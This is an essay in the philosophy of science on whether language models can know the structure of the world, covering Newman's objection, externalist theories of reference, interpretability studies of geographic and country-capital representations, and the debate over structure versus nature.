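Worrall and Elie Zahar accept that a Ramsey sentence expresses only a theory's empirical content, but they argue that this content is enough for a form of realism. Their reply is less attractive for language models, because the empirical content of a text-trained model would include only patterns of tokens, while that of physics includes eclipses and the colour of flames. A defender who accepted this would concede most of what the sceptics believe.

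Joseph Melia and Juha Saatsi question whether we should replace every word that applies to unobservable things. Mixed predicates apply to both observable and unobservable things. We know what "smaller than" means because we have compared plums with peas, and we can use it in the same sense of viruses. If we keep this phrase in a Ramsey sentence that begins "There is something smaller than a grain of dust that...", an arbitrary list of pairs can no longer guarantee its truth, because there might be nothing that small.

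Demopoulos replied that a Ramsey sentence which keeps its mixed predicates is still true whenever the original theory is satisfied. He concluded that its content is the theory's observational content plus a claim about how many things there are. This seems right about the replaced terms, since nothing in the sentence distinguishes a virus from any other small thing that fits the description. But a claim about the size of something nobody can see is observational only in a loose sense. Mixed predicates let us say something substantial about unobservable things, though probably less than a realist would like.

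A text-trained model has few mixed predicates. It can encounter three tokens, or the same token twice, and "three" and "same" apply to coconuts in the sense they apply to tokens. However, Newman already allowed that structure tells us about number. "First" and "second" apply to the order of words in a passage and to the order of runners in a race, but the passage doesn't show what it is for one runner to finish before another. A model's knowledge of language also escapes the objection, since the model encounters words and sentences, but neither this knowledge nor the mixed predicates tell it much about coconuts.

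Melia and Saatsi also suggest a reply that restricts which relations count. Most of the 512 relations over the teapot, the Moon and Napoleon are arbitrary lists of pairs, but "lighter than" is a natural relation, one that reflects a real similarity or difference between things. The claim that some natural relation puts three things in order could be false, so it gives us more information than how many things there are. We could similarly require that the relation be causally important.

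Demopoulos objects that scientists sometimes make significant claims about relations that are not natural, and that people can understand a theory without any commitment about which relations are natural. The first objection is a bigger problem for models because so much of their training text concerns human conventions. "Costs more than" and "is married to" matter a great deal in that text but are not natural in the way that "lighter than" is.

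Restricting the relations may also not settle which thing is which. Suppose a model has learned the distances between all the towns in a country, and we grant that these distances are real. A mirror image of the map would fit them equally well. If three towns were equally far from one another, and nothing else distinguished them, we could swap their names without changing any distances.

Ladyman thinks ontic structural realism avoids Newman's objection because it does not treat relations as lists of pairs. He may be right, but his reply does not explain how a model could have learned about one relation rather than another with the same structure.

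The causal version of the restriction is more promising for models. People usually write that Ajax admires Betty because he does, and the arbitrary relation in the permuted interpretation had no part in producing the sentence. Exploited correspondence, discussed later with how models use structure, offers a similar way to exclude arbitrary matches. The causes of a text also matter because its words referred to things before any model processed them.

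### Words with a history

Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, argue that the words a model produces may refer to things in the world even though its only input is text. In their example, ants walking across the sand at a picnic happen to form the pattern "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and a friend called Luke texts the same words. Luke's message is about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, and is false because Kurt Gödel proved the result, whereas the ants' pattern is not about anyone.

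Suppose everything Luke has heard about Peano comes from a short article consisting of that false sentence. His only substantial belief about Peano is then true of Gödel. Luke is still clearly talking about Peano when he uses the name, but he would be talking about Gödel if a name referred to whoever fitted the speaker's beliefs. Mandelkern and Linzen explain why Luke refers to Peano with externalism, the view that reference depends partly on facts outside the speaker's mind. Luke's use of the name traces back through other people's uses to Peano, and Luke does not need to know this history.

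Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth example makes the same point about general terms. Twin Earth is just like Earth, except that the liquid in its rivers looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition, XYZ. Before anyone on either planet knew chemistry, people on both would have had the same beliefs about what they called "water". But the word referred to H₂O here and to XYZ there, because those were the liquids that people on each planet had been talking about.

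If Mandelkern and Linzen are right, the model's position differs from the one Newman described. Newman considered someone who knows only that some relation or other has a certain structure. The words in a model's training text already refer to particular things, because people had used them to talk about those things. The permuted interpretation assigns "Ajax" the wrong referent, because people gave Ajax that name and used it to talk about him, and no such history connects the name with Betty.

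A sceptic could reinterpret "gave" and "used" as well, so that our story about the name's history is also true under the permuted interpretation. However, externalists hold that the history itself determines what the name refers to, whether or not anyone describes it. Reinterpreting our description of that history does not change who received the name.

Mandelkern and Linzen think that whether models' words refer depends on whether the models belong to a speech community in the relevant sense. They see some reason to think models do, because models use language in fairly ordinary ways, but they do not claim to have proved that models' words refer. They also consider whether a speaker must at least intend to use a name as other people do. Young children refer successfully although few could explain what a speech community is, so any such intention must be very undemanding. Mandelkern and Linzen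 leave open whether models can have such an intention.

### Whether history is enough

In *Language Models and Externalism*, a 2025 reply, Ostertag argues that a word's history cannot determine its reference by itself. He relies on the premise that an explanation must identify a difference between what happened and some alternative. For example, paresis, a form of paralysis, develops only in people with untreated syphilis, and in only about one in ten of them. If John has paresis and José does not, untreated syphilis can explain the difference only if José did not also have untreated syphilis.

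History explains why "water" refers to H₂O and not to XYZ, since people on Earth have used the word around H₂O and never around XYZ. But every sample of H₂O contains oxygen, so the same history also connects the word to oxygen. History alone therefore can't explain why "water" refers to H₂O and not to oxygen.

Ostertag considers whether deference to chemists could solve the problem. Chemists also use "water" only where there is oxygen, so we would have to add that they apply it to pure samples of H₂O and not to pure samples of oxygen. But chemists don't use the word consistently enough for this to work. A chemist who asks for more warm water to heat a flask will accept what comes out of the tap, but may mean something more specific in an experiment that is sensitive to isotopes. Ordinary speakers would have to defer to only some of these uses, and it is hard to explain how they do so without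 mentioning their beliefs.

This is a good argument against the view that a word's history alone determines what it refers to, but combining history with structure may answer it. Text describes water as a liquid that people drink and oxygen as a gas that they breathe. Newman's objection was that such a description fits too many things if we can choose freely what "liquid" and "drink" stand for. If the history of each word leaves only a few candidates for what it refers to, the relations between the words may be enough to decide among them. Mandelkern and Linzen allow for something like this when they suggest that a speaker may need to draw some of the usual inferences from a word to refer with it. They see no special difficulty for models here, because connections between words are what models learn best.

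People do refer to water and not to oxygen, so something must have fixed what the word "water" refers to. If a model could inherit that reference from people, it would not have to be fixed again. Ostertag doubts that a model can. Saul Kripke, whose work inspired this kind of externalism, held that someone who learns a name from another person must intend to use it with the same reference. In Kripke's example, someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is not talking about the emperor. Ostertag accepts that models' words could refer if models had such intentions or if reference did not require them, but he doubts both.

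### Training in place of intention

Koch argues in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* that a model can inherit reference even if it has no intentions or other mental states. He takes the intention in Kripke's account to ensure that a learner will use a name as other people have used it, which excludes cases like the aardvark. According to Koch, a language model's design ensures this instead, because developers build models to use words as they are used in the training texts.

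Koch distinguishes between learning a name and using it later. We usually say familiar names automatically, without an intention about whom they refer to. So once a speaker has learned a name, it keeps its reference as long as the speaker does not intend to use it differently. A model without intentions trivially meets this condition. Learning a name requires more than the absence of a contrary intention, and Koch thinks that training provides what is needed.

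He extends the argument to words for natural kinds, such as "gold" and "electron", and to social terms such as "money". People can introduce a word like "gold" by pointing to samples and deciding that it applies to everything of the same kind. Others can then use the word without having seen a sample, just as they can use the name of someone they have never met.

In *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, Green objects to the claim that models use words in the same way as the people who wrote their training text. A person may call a beach ball red while looking at it, or use words to apologize or give a warning. If models have no mental states, as Koch assumes, they cannot do these things. Green also thinks that Koch overlooks implicit intentions, like those that guide us when we walk or eat. If a speaker sincerely told us that she had not intended to refer to anyone when she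 said "Barack Obama", we would start to doubt that she had referred to him.

The first objection is less damaging than it looks, because Koch needs only the claim that training preserves what words refer to, and this could be true even if a model cannot use "red" to describe something it sees. The point about implicit intentions is more serious, because it suggests that people do more than avoid contrary intentions when they use a name. But this point is about how people refer, so it leaves open whether something else could play the same role in a machine.

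Green agrees that models' words refer and offers what he considers a simpler argument. Someone who speaks no Swahili could say "Mbwa anabweka", knowing only that the first word is a noun and the second a verb. The sentence would still mean that the dog barks, and "mbwa" would still refer to dogs. The philosopher J. L. Austin called this a phatic act, which is uttering words as words of a language and in accordance with its grammar. Dust that happened to settle in the shape of the same letters would not contain any words. There is strong evidence that models are sensitive to grammar, so Green concludes that they perform phatic acts and that their words have their usual meanings. His argument also covers words such as "not" and "every", which do not name anything.

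This avoids the problem of intentions, but it probably still depends on history. A program that follows an invented grammar could happen to produce "Mbwa anabweka". The program would be sensitive to grammar, but its output would not be a Swahili sentence about a dog. The speaker in Green's example differs from the program because he got his words from people who speak Swahili.

### Words and internal vectors

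These arguments concern the words a model produces. But what a model knows depends on its internal vectors, and a sentence about Paris could refer to Paris even if none of the vectors behind it did. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière discuss both kinds of reference in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. They start from a thought experiment by the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, in which someone who knows no language tries to learn Chinese from a Chinese-only dictionary, where each entry leads only to more Chinese words. A text-trained model seems to have the same problem, with vectors in place of words.

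Coelho Mollo and Millière note that researchers use the word "grounding" for five different connections:

- Referential grounding connects a representation with a thing in the world, such as the word "dog" with dogs.
- Sensorimotor grounding connects it with representations of sights, sounds or movements.
- Relational grounding connects it with other words, such as "dog" with "pet" and "furry".
- Communicative grounding is the process by which two speakers make sure that they understand each other.
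- Epistemic grounding connects words with facts in a store of information, such as a medical database.

In these terms, Newman's objection is that relational grounding does not provide referential grounding. Coelho Mollo and Millière agree that referential grounding is the kind that matters, but they argue that some language models have it because they stand in suitable causal and historical relations to the world. They think this is especially likely for models trained further on human judgements of their answers.

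Human judgements could make a difference because a person can check an answer and correct an error that many writers share. If someone looks at a map before marking an answer about Paris right or wrong, the position of Paris affects how training changes the model's internal vectors. This gives some reason to think that the vectors come to represent the city itself and not just what people write about it, though only to the extent that the judges check.

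### Reference without knowledge of the referent

If a model's words and vectors refer to particular things, Newman's objection fails for that model. "Paris is north of Lyon" is then a claim about two French cities, and it could be false no matter how many things the world contains. But this does not show that the model knows what Paris is like. Luke can refer to Peano although he knows almost nothing about him. Putnam pointed out that people who, like him, cannot tell an elm from a beech can still use "elm" to refer to elms, because they rely on experts to tell the trees apart.

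Mandelkern and Linzen imagine a man, Izzy, whose situation resembles a text-trained model's. He has lived since birth in a chamber where he can sense nothing but a screen that displays text and lets him reply with his brainwaves. They think most people would accept that Izzy can refer to Peano once he has learned to use the screen well. If so, he can presumably also refer to the sea, and ask sensible questions about tides, without knowing what the sea looks or sounds like.

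Inherited reference therefore puts a model in a position more like a mild structural realist's than Russell's in 1927. A model whose words refer can represent that a particular relation, "north of", holds between two particular cities. It may still know nothing about those cities beyond how they relate to other things. According to structural realists, physicists are in a similar position with electrons, since they can use the word "electron" to refer to electrons without knowing their nature.

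Inherited reference also requires little of the speaker. The man who repeats a Swahili sentence has produced a word that refers to dogs, but repeating it doesn't teach him that dogs bark, or even that he has mentioned a dog. Koch and Green both separate what a word refers to from what a speaker uses it to refer to, and they argue only about the first. So inherited reference can make a model's sentences about something, but whether the model knows anything about it depends on the model's internal vectors and how it uses them.

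### Labelled examples and images

A labelled example connects a word directly with a case. The three names can be matched with the three people in six ways. Pointing to Ajax and saying his name leaves two of them, and then doing the same for Betty leaves one. But this method is slow when there are many words. There are about 6.4 quadrillion ways to match 18 colour words with 18 colours, and three labels still leave about 1.3 trillion. If we could interpret the relations between colours however we liked, a few labels would hardly help.

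Labels help far more once the relations have a definite interpretation. Suppose again that a model knows the real distances between all the towns in a country. If we show it where three towns are on a map, and they are not in a straight line, it can work out where all the others must be and rule out the mirror image. This may be why GPT-3 needed only a few examples to apply direction words to new grids in Patel and Pavlick's experiment. If it had picked up an arbitrary relation that merely agreed with the examples, it would probably have given wrong answers on the new grids. However, GPT-3 received those grids as text, so the labels connected "north" with patterns of tokens and not with anything in the physical world.

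Images would give a model many more mixed predicates. "Round" and "brown" would apply both to coconuts in photographs and to coconuts the model had only read about. The model could also pick out a coconut from other objects. It would then be more like the scientists Melia and Saatsi had in mind, who understand some words from observation and use them to describe what they have not observed.

Coelho Mollo and Millière nevertheless argue that images are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. A model that connects the word "dog" with a vector computed from a photograph has only connected one representation with another, and we still have to explain what connects the vector with dogs. Part of the explanation is that light from a dog reached the camera. This is also a causal history, but it is much shorter than one that passes through everybody who has written about dogs.

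## Whether the structure belongs to the world or to human description

Even if "Paris" in a model's output refers to Paris, the structure of the model's internal vectors may come from how people write about cities and not from the cities. The two sources are hard to tell apart because people often write what is true, so a model that matches patterns of word use will also match the world in many respects. A structural realist about models needs to know whether the model depends on its match to word use or its match to the world.

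### Matches at second hand

The psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman introduced the idea of second-order isomorphism in 1970. They had people judge how similar the shapes of American states were, once from the states' names and once from drawings of their outlines, and the two sets of judgements largely agreed. Shepard and Chipman inferred only that the representation of Colorado is more like that of Wyoming than that of Florida, not that anyone has a Colorado-shaped pattern in the brain.

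This kind of match can pass along a chain. Suppose that the similarities among a model's vectors match similarities in how people use words, and that these match similarities among things. If both matches are perfect, the vectors must match the things as well, even if the model relies only on word use. Imperfect matches also pass along if they are strong enough. By a standard result about correlations, if both matches are correlations of 0.9, the correlation between vectors and things must be at least

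0.9 × 0.9 − √((1 − 0.9²)(1 − 0.9²)) = 0.62

If both are 0.5, the third can be anywhere between −0.5 and 1.

A match between vectors and the world doesn't show what produced the match. In the colour experiments by Abdou and colleagues, FastText, an older method, did almost as well as the best language model. The models' vectors may therefore match colour as a side effect of matching word use.

### What a colour space measures

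The colour structure that the models matched depends partly on human vision. It comes from CIELAB, a colour space that the International Commission on Illumination adopted in 1976. To place a colour in CIELAB, one measures the amount of light at each wavelength, weights those amounts by the responses of an average human observer, and converts the three resulting totals into a position.

Physically different lights can therefore have the same position in CIELAB. An old sodium street lamp gives off yellow light with a wavelength of about 589 nanometres. A phone screen produces yellow by mixing red and green light, with much less light at that wavelength. The two can look identical to a person, and CIELAB then gives them the same position.

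CIELAB also contains relations that wavelengths do not have. Red and blue light are near opposite ends of the visible range, but people see purple as lying between red and blue, and most purples correspond to no single wavelength. CIELAB arranges hues in a circle, as people see them, although wavelengths form a line. A match between a model and CIELAB shows that text can pass on structure that comes from the people describing colors. It does not show that the model has learned the physics of light, although the model may have learned some of that separately from textbooks.

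The circle is also a problem for Russell's mirroring premise, because it is a relation among percepts without a counterpart in the order of wavelengths. Two lights that look the same, by contrast, show only that perception misses some differences, as with the distant man who may or may not be frowning.

Human colour vision is still part of the world, so a model that encodes its structure has learned something true about people. Maps record spatial relations that do not depend on people. People chose to measure longitude from Greenwich, but that choice did not put Paris north of Lyon. Capital cities are an intermediate case, because people decide which city is the capital, but they do so by law and not by writing sentences about it. Maps and capitals therefore both involve facts apart from the text, and we can ask whether a model depends on its match with those facts.

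### When a match explains success

Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, asks when a structural match allows a model to represent the world. Newman's result shows that such matches are too easy to find. Williams adds that even a striking match may be a coincidence or a by-product of a match with something else, such as patterns of word use.

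He answers that the model must exploit the match. An exploited correspondence is a structural match that a system uses and that explains its success. The standard example is the rat brain, which has cells that are each most active in a particular place. Cells for neighbouring places tend to excite each other, so the connections among the cells match the layout of the places. On several theories of how rats plan routes, the brain finds the shortest way to a goal by running through these connections while the rat is still. The rat does better when the cells match the maze more closely.

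Drawing on the philosopher Nicholas Shea, Williams gives two conditions for exploitation. The first is that processing must be sensitive to the internal relations. Suppose neurons differ slightly in colour and their shades happen to match some pattern in the environment. The brain could not use this match, because nothing in it responds to the colour of a neuron.

The second condition is that the system's success must depend on the match. Distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might happen to match distances between asteroids in another galaxy. Even if the frog's brain responded to those internal distances, the asteroids would have nothing to do with how well the frog caught flies.

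The second condition is harder to apply to a text-trained model. A rat succeeds when it reaches the food, but a model only produces text, and we can describe the same output as a true answer or as a likely continuation.

### Warsaw and Kraków

Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków. The news spreads slowly, nobody retrains the model, and most people still complete "The capital of Poland is" with "Warsaw". "Warsaw" is now a failure if the model's task is to name the capital, but still a success if its task is to predict what people write.

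Suppose that 95 of the next 100 texts continue with "Warsaw" and 5 with "Kraków". A model that gives these words probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 has an average training penalty of about 0.20. A better-informed model that reverses the two probabilities has an average penalty of about 2.85, so further training on these texts would push it towards "Warsaw", the out-of-date answer.

Williams decides which task a model has by looking at the process that established its behaviour, as Shea does for animals. Frogs snap at small black things because these were usually flies, which fed them, so a frog that catches something inedible has failed. In next-token training, every adjustment depends on which token came next, so the task of a model with no other training is to predict likely text.

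Training on human judgements sets a different standard. Reviewers compare pairs of answers, and developers use the reviewers' preferences to train a second network that scores the model's output. If reviewers prefer an answer because it is true, its truth has helped to shape the model. Williams concludes that such a model can have the task of giving true answers, in which case "Warsaw" is a mistake.

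This conclusion seems right in principle, but the link with truth is weaker than the link between frogs and flies. A reviewer who hasn't heard about the move to Kraków will reward "Warsaw" as readily as before, whereas a pebble that looks like a fly can't feed a frog.

The task also doesn't determine how a model performs it. Williams points out that a model trained only to predict text might work out the real capital as an intermediate step. If it were continuing a story told by someone who is bad at geography, it could start from the true answer and then change it to a plausible mistake. Or it could produce the same text by relying directly on patterns that link one group of words, such as "Poland" and "France", with another, such as "Warsaw" and "Paris".

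### A vector that turns countries into capitals

Some evidence supports the first condition, that processing is sensitive to relations among vectors. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, studied GPT2-Medium, a small model with 24 layers. They gave it the capital of France as an example and asked for the capital of Poland. They then converted the vector at successive layers into a prediction, as if the model had stopped there. For several layers the top prediction was "Poland", and at layer 19 it changed to "Warsaw".

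The change came from a vector that part of the layer had added. Merullo and colleagues saved this vector and inserted it while the model processed a meaningless text repeating the words "table mug free China". Nothing in the text concerned capitals, but "Beijing" rose to the top of the model's predictions. The same vector often worked for other countries. On average, it moved the right capital from about tenth place to third, and in 21.3 per cent of cases it made the capital the top word.

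In about 37 per cent of cases the vector had no real effect. Merullo and colleagues suspect that the model only weakly associated some countries with their capitals, perhaps because texts rarely mention those countries. They found a weaker effect on capitals in GPT-J, a larger model. They also found no sign of the mechanism for relations that are not one-to-one, as when several countries share an official language. The evidence therefore covers only some relations, and Williams argues that researchers have to check the first condition case by case.

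The experiment does not show whether the second condition holds. Merullo and colleagues also found a vector that turns "brown" into "Brown" and one that puts verbs into the past tense. The model adds a vector both to capitalize a word, which is a matter of spelling, and to name Warsaw as Poland's capital, which is a fact about Poland. We therefore cannot tell from finding such a vector which kind of fact the model has captured.

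Later work separates meaning from spelling more cleanly. *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (2025) notes that a model may encode that a boat floats on water, but also that "boat" begins with "b" and looks like "coat". The paper proposes that arithmetic on meanings works only in the part of the vectors that carries meaning. It also reports that arithmetic designed for surface features identifies a word's first letter much more accurately than arithmetic on the whole vector. This distinction is useful, but Williams needs a different one, because information about the meaning of "boat" could still be information about how people use the word rather than about boats.

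### Tightening one match at a time

Williams proposes a more direct test. People may mention Australia more often with Sydney than with its capital, Canberra, and Nigeria more often with Lagos than with its capital, Abuja. If so, the pairs of countries and capitals differ from the most common pairs of words. A researcher could alter the vectors in one layer to match the country and capital pairs more closely, and in a separate run alter them to match the common word pairs more closely. If the first change improved the model's performance more, that would be evidence that the model uses the match with the world. Weakening each match in turn should support the same conclusion, because performance should fall more when the researcher weakens the match that the model uses.

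The measure of performance has to suit the model's training. It is the probability the model gives to what people write if the model has learned only to predict text, and whether its answers are true if it has had further training on human judgements.

The common pairs are only a rough measure of word use, though. Writers who begin "The capital of Australia is" usually continue with "Canberra", so a model could follow word use closely and still name the right city. A stricter test would use facts that follow from what people have written but that nobody has written down, such as which of two obscure villages is further north. If a model predicted a new, accurate text about the villages better when its internal representation matched their real positions more closely, an internal map would explain this better than a record of which words go together.

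Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, carried out part of the test that Williams describes. To find out whether models use the kind of map that Gurnee and Tegmark had found, they trained probes to read latitude and longitude from two smaller models. They then used the probe to alter a city's vector halfway through GPT-Neo, which has 1.3 billion parameters, as the model completed sentences of the form "Paris is located in the country of". The changes moved the city's apparent position closer to the true one or further away.

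When Chen and colleagues moved cities away from their true positions, the share of correct answers fell almost to zero, but moving cities closer raised it by only 0.18 percentage points. They suggest that the model was already close to the best it could do. The gain may also have been small because naming a country doesn't require a precise location, since any point in Poland gives the same answer.

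In a related experiment, they trained a separate classifier to name a city's country from the model's final vectors. Random changes to the vectors did not affect its accuracy, which suggests that the direction of the change mattered. When they moved Tokyo towards Buenos Aires, the scores of South American countries rose and those of Asian countries fell, though not by enough to change the classifier's answer. They do not report trying random changes in the sentence-completion test, so the large drop there may be partly due to vectors so unusual that the later layers could not process them properly.

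Williams has two reservations about using this study to settle his question. First, both models had learned only to predict text, so the researchers should have measured success by the probability of what people write, not by the true country. Second, they altered only how well the vectors matched geography and did not compare this with how well they matched word use. The results are therefore ambiguous, because a change that moves Tokyo away from Japan on the map may also move its vector away from those of words that often occur near "Tokyo", including "Japan".

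In the *Mind & Language* version of the paper, Williams calls it a live possibility that text-trained models represent the world through structural matches, but says that researchers must first rule out more modest interpretations. If the test favoured the view that a model's structure matches the world, it would support the claim a structural realist would like to make, that the model has and uses the relations among cities it has never encountered. If it favoured the view that the structure matches only word use, the model would have the world's structure only where writers had reported it correctly. The model could still learn a good deal about the world, along with writers' mistakes, much as a mapmaker can learn about a city's streets by copying an old map without visiting.

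### Models of language

Some philosophers and linguists hold that a model captures language itself. In *Are AI language models scientific models of language?*, Ladyman and Nefdt argue that language models can capture the modal structure of language, even if they do not reveal the mechanisms behind it. Ladyman also defends ontic structural realism, and here too modal structure covers what could or would happen as well as what does. Kepler's account of the solar system leaves out the force that moves the planets, but it implies that Venus must show phases like the Moon's. Similarly, a language model might capture which sentences are possible in English without representing how a human mind produces them.

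Part of their evidence is about grammar. In "The keys to the cabinet are here", the verb agrees with "keys", although "cabinet" is nearer. Tal Linzen and colleagues trained a network to predict whether the verb in such sentences would be singular or plural. It was right 99 per cent of the time, and 82 per cent of the time even with four misleading nouns between the subject and the verb. The researchers trained this network specifically for the task, so the result shows that such networks can learn agreement, but not that they learn it from next-token prediction. Ladyman and Nefdt also cite evidence that language models are sensitive to how the meanings of words combine and to what speakers imply.

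If the structure belongs to human description, structural realism about models can still be true, but it is about language rather than the things language describes. A model would know the structure of language without knowing what produces it. Newman's objection does not apply to such knowledge, but nothing would follow from it about Paris or Lyon. Ladyman and Nefdt leave open whether the structure of language also carries information about other things.

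The structure of language seems bound to carry some of the structure of the world. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków, people would eventually write that Kraków is the capital. Facts about what people would write if things were different are part of the modal structure of language, and some of these facts depend on Polish politics. A model that captured all of this modal structure would therefore have to capture some structure outside language too.

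Borchmann (2025), in *Language Models Model Language*, separates language from the world more sharply. He follows the Polish linguist Witold Mańczak, who defined language as everything people say and write and believed that frequency of use organises it. For Mańczak, even the difference between a rule and an exception is a matter of frequency. Borchmann describes language as "a self-contained universe of texts". Like Piantadosi and Hill, he holds that a word such as "justice" gets its meaning mainly from its links with other words, and he thinks it is a mistake to also demand contact with the physical world.

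If this view is right, structural realism fails as a claim about what models know of the world. The view fits next-token training well, and it explains why a fluent model can state falsehoods with confidence, since false sentences are as much a part of language as true ones. But it does not explain why text contains enough geography for a probe to recover a map. The obvious reason is that people who wrote about French towns knew roughly where they were. If texts were self-contained, their match with the Earth's surface would be a coincidence, and the no-miracles argument is a reason not to accept coincidences of that kind.

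Mańczak's own position was also more moderate. He compared definitions to mathematical proofs, which have to start from axioms. He held that we can't define every word using other words, so we must take the meanings of some words as self-evident. So even on his account, the links between words don't supply all of their meaning.

### Models of suitable text

Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, rejects the assumption that structure determines what a model represents. An inaccurate map of Lisbon is still a map of Lisbon. Someone who uses it to navigate Brussels is misusing it, and their intention doesn't make it a map of Brussels. Ruyant thinks that what a map or a scientific model represents depends on norms about how to use it, which come from its makers, institutions or established practice.

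Ruyant also doubts that the structure of a language model resembles any one thing. Training text mixes the rules of a language with facts and anecdotes, so a model learns both how to use the word "planet" and that astronomers stopped classifying Pluto as one in 2006. Developers also remove insults and low-quality pages from the text, and later train the model to be a helpful assistant. Ruyant argues that the resulting model represents a class of appropriate texts that its makers have constructed for their own purposes, and that someone who talks to a chatbot is using it to imagine how a suitable conversation would go.

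Ruyant gives three reasons for thinking that a model does not represent the world directly. First, many tokens are fragments that stand for nothing, such as "und", "es" and "ired", into which some models split "undesired". Second, developers train models on texts, not on measurements of the world. Third, they call the results language models. None of these reasons is decisive. The letters in "Paris" stand for nothing individually, but the word still names a city. A student who learns about Peru entirely from books is still learning about Peru. The name "language model" may show only what the first developers had in mind.

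Ruyant's own theory could support the opposite conclusion. If established practice can determine what a model represents, and people regularly consult chatbots for facts that developers have trained them to get right, then the world may become part of what these models represent. Ruyant regards using chatbots this way as a misuse that companies encourage. This is partly because he considers the models untrustworthy for that purpose, a reason that would weaken if they became more accurate.

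If Ruyant is right, structural realism fails as an account of what models represent, because a model could share the structure of a map of France without representing France. The model's answers could still depend on that structure. He accepts that language reflects some aspects of the world, so people can draw conclusions about the world from what a model shows them about language. On this view, the knowledge belongs to the user. A person who reads "Paris is north of Lyon" in a model's output can connect the sentence with the two cities and check it against a map.

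## Whether relations can be known apart from the things related

Unlike a person, a text-trained model cannot visit Paris or Lyon. Saying that it therefore knows how the cities relate but not what they are like assumes that we can separate structure from nature, which some critics of structural realism deny.

### Where structure stops and nature begins

As Frigg and Votsis explain, Stathis Psillos objects that structure and nature form a continuum. A physicist asked what an electron is might mention its mass, which is how strongly it resists being accelerated, and its charge, which is how it pushes and pulls other charged things. Chakravartty (2004), in *Structuralism as a form of scientific realism*, quotes Psillos as saying that when scientists talk about an entity's nature, they normally ascribe a group of basic properties and relations to it, then describe its behavior with equations.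 If so, a full account of how an electron behaves and relates to other things is an account of what it is. Anyone who thinks something is still missing has to say what, and their answer will probably be another property or relation.

Psillos also argues that the nature of a thing is no less knowable than its structure. If he is right, a model that can explain how coconuts grow, float and crack open knows part of what a coconut is. People would know more about coconuts than the model does, but their knowledge would be of the same kind.

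Frigg and Votsis reply that talk of natures is a distraction and that we can draw a sharp line without it. They distinguish between a relation's extension, the list of things for which it holds, and its meaning. Votsis (2007), in *Uninterpreted Equations and the Structure-Nature Distinction*, draws a similar line. A description is structural if it fits every isomorphic system equally well, and every description either passes this test or fails it. "Some relation puts these three metals in order" passes, but "mercury is denser than iron" fails. On knowability, Frigg and Votsis argue that a relation's meaning is harder to know than its extension, because scientists have often changed their minds about what a theoretical term means while keeping most of the list of things it applies to.

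This line is sharp, but it counts a great deal as nature rather than structure. "Electrons repel one another" specifies which relation holds, so it already goes beyond structure. The reply therefore protects only the strictest version of structural realism, which is also the version most exposed to Newman's objection. A milder structural realist, who thinks we know that electrons repel one another, has to draw the line elsewhere and still has to answer Psillos. The line also doesn't capture what a model seems to lack. If a model's words refer, then a model that encodes "mercury is denser than iron" has gone beyond structure, although it has never encountered either metal.

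### What makes a relation hold

Chakravartty argues that knowing the relations between things includes knowing something about their natures. He borrows Michael Redhead's distinction between abstract and concrete structure. A blueprint and a house have the same abstract structure, because their parts match one to one. The house's concrete structure also includes what the parts are and how they relate, such as beams that hold up a roof. Chakravartty thinks scientists discover concrete structures.

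Concrete relations hold because of what Chakravartty calls causal properties, which dispose things to behave in certain ways. A body's mass, for example, disposes it to accelerate when a force acts on it. Anyone who knows that coconuts float in seawater also knows that they have some property that makes them float. So Chakravartty denies that we can know structures without knowing natures.

He nevertheless disagrees with Psillos about whether the two are distinct. A thing always has its nature, but many of its relations hold only some of the time. A coconut that stays on a shelf in a mountain village never floats in the sea, but it still has whatever would make it float.

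If structural knowledge includes knowledge of things' natures, structural realism may seem to place no limit on what we should believe, as David Papineau complained. Chakravartty answers that we should believe only in detection properties, the properties that cause our instruments to respond as they do. In Fresnel's case these are the intensity and direction of light. The ether is auxiliary, since the equations for reflected light do not require it. Frigg and Votsis doubt that this improves on Worrall's view, since Worrall could treat the same intensities as things we observe.

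An epistemic structural realist can also reply that knowing there is a property that makes coconuts float is different from knowing what the property is. We can find out what it is in this case, because the husk traps air, which makes the whole coconut less dense than seawater. But this explains one disposition by others, such as the tendency of the husk's fibres to keep water out. We can continue until we reach particles with no known parts, such as the electron, whose charge physicists describe only by what it does.

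Chakravartty deliberately leaves open whether a causal property is nothing more than its dispositions or something further that underlies them. Whether we can know relations apart from the things related depends on the answer. If charge is just a disposition to attract and repel, then anyone who knows the relation knows the property. If something underlies the disposition, we know it only as "whatever makes electrons repel one another", which is how a Ramsey sentence would describe it.

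### Five things a model can discuss

What remains unknown once we know all of a thing's relations depends on the thing. A chess bishop is an easy case. Number the columns and rows of the board from 1 to 8. A bishop can move from square (a, b) to square (c, d) only if

|a − c| = |b − d|

and no piece stands in between. So it can go from (3, 1) to (6, 4), since both differences are 3. If we add the rules about captures, starting positions and how to win, we have said everything there is to say about what a bishop is. Players who lose the piece can use a bottle cap. A model that has never touched a carved bishop is therefore not ignorant of anything about bishops, because a bottle cap feels quite different and does just as well.

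In 1965 the philosopher Paul Benacerraf pointed out that mathematicians can construct the numbers from sets in more than one way. In one construction the number 1 is a member of the number 3, and in another it is not, but arithmetic gives the same results in both. He concluded that numbers are not sets, and that being the number three is just having a certain place in a sequence. On this view, someone who knows how seven relates to the other numbers has nothing left to learn about what seven is. If numbers do have some further nature, mathematicians know no more about it than a language model does.

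Electric charge is harder. The force between two charges at a distance r is

F = k q₁ q₂ / r²

where k is a constant, and a positive F means that the charges repel. If we reverse the signs of both charges, F stays the same, so this law does not tell us what makes a charge positive rather than negative. Frigg and Votsis describe a more thorough exchange. According to a theorem of quantum field theory, the equations still hold if we reverse every charge, replace the world with its mirror image and reverse the direction of time. They consider the result a different world with the same structure. If they are right, there is something about positive charge that the equations leave out, and physicists are missing it too. Someone who thinks that charge is only a matter of relations would say that these are two descriptions of one world. An electric shock doesn't help to decide, since it teaches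 us only how charge affects our nerves.

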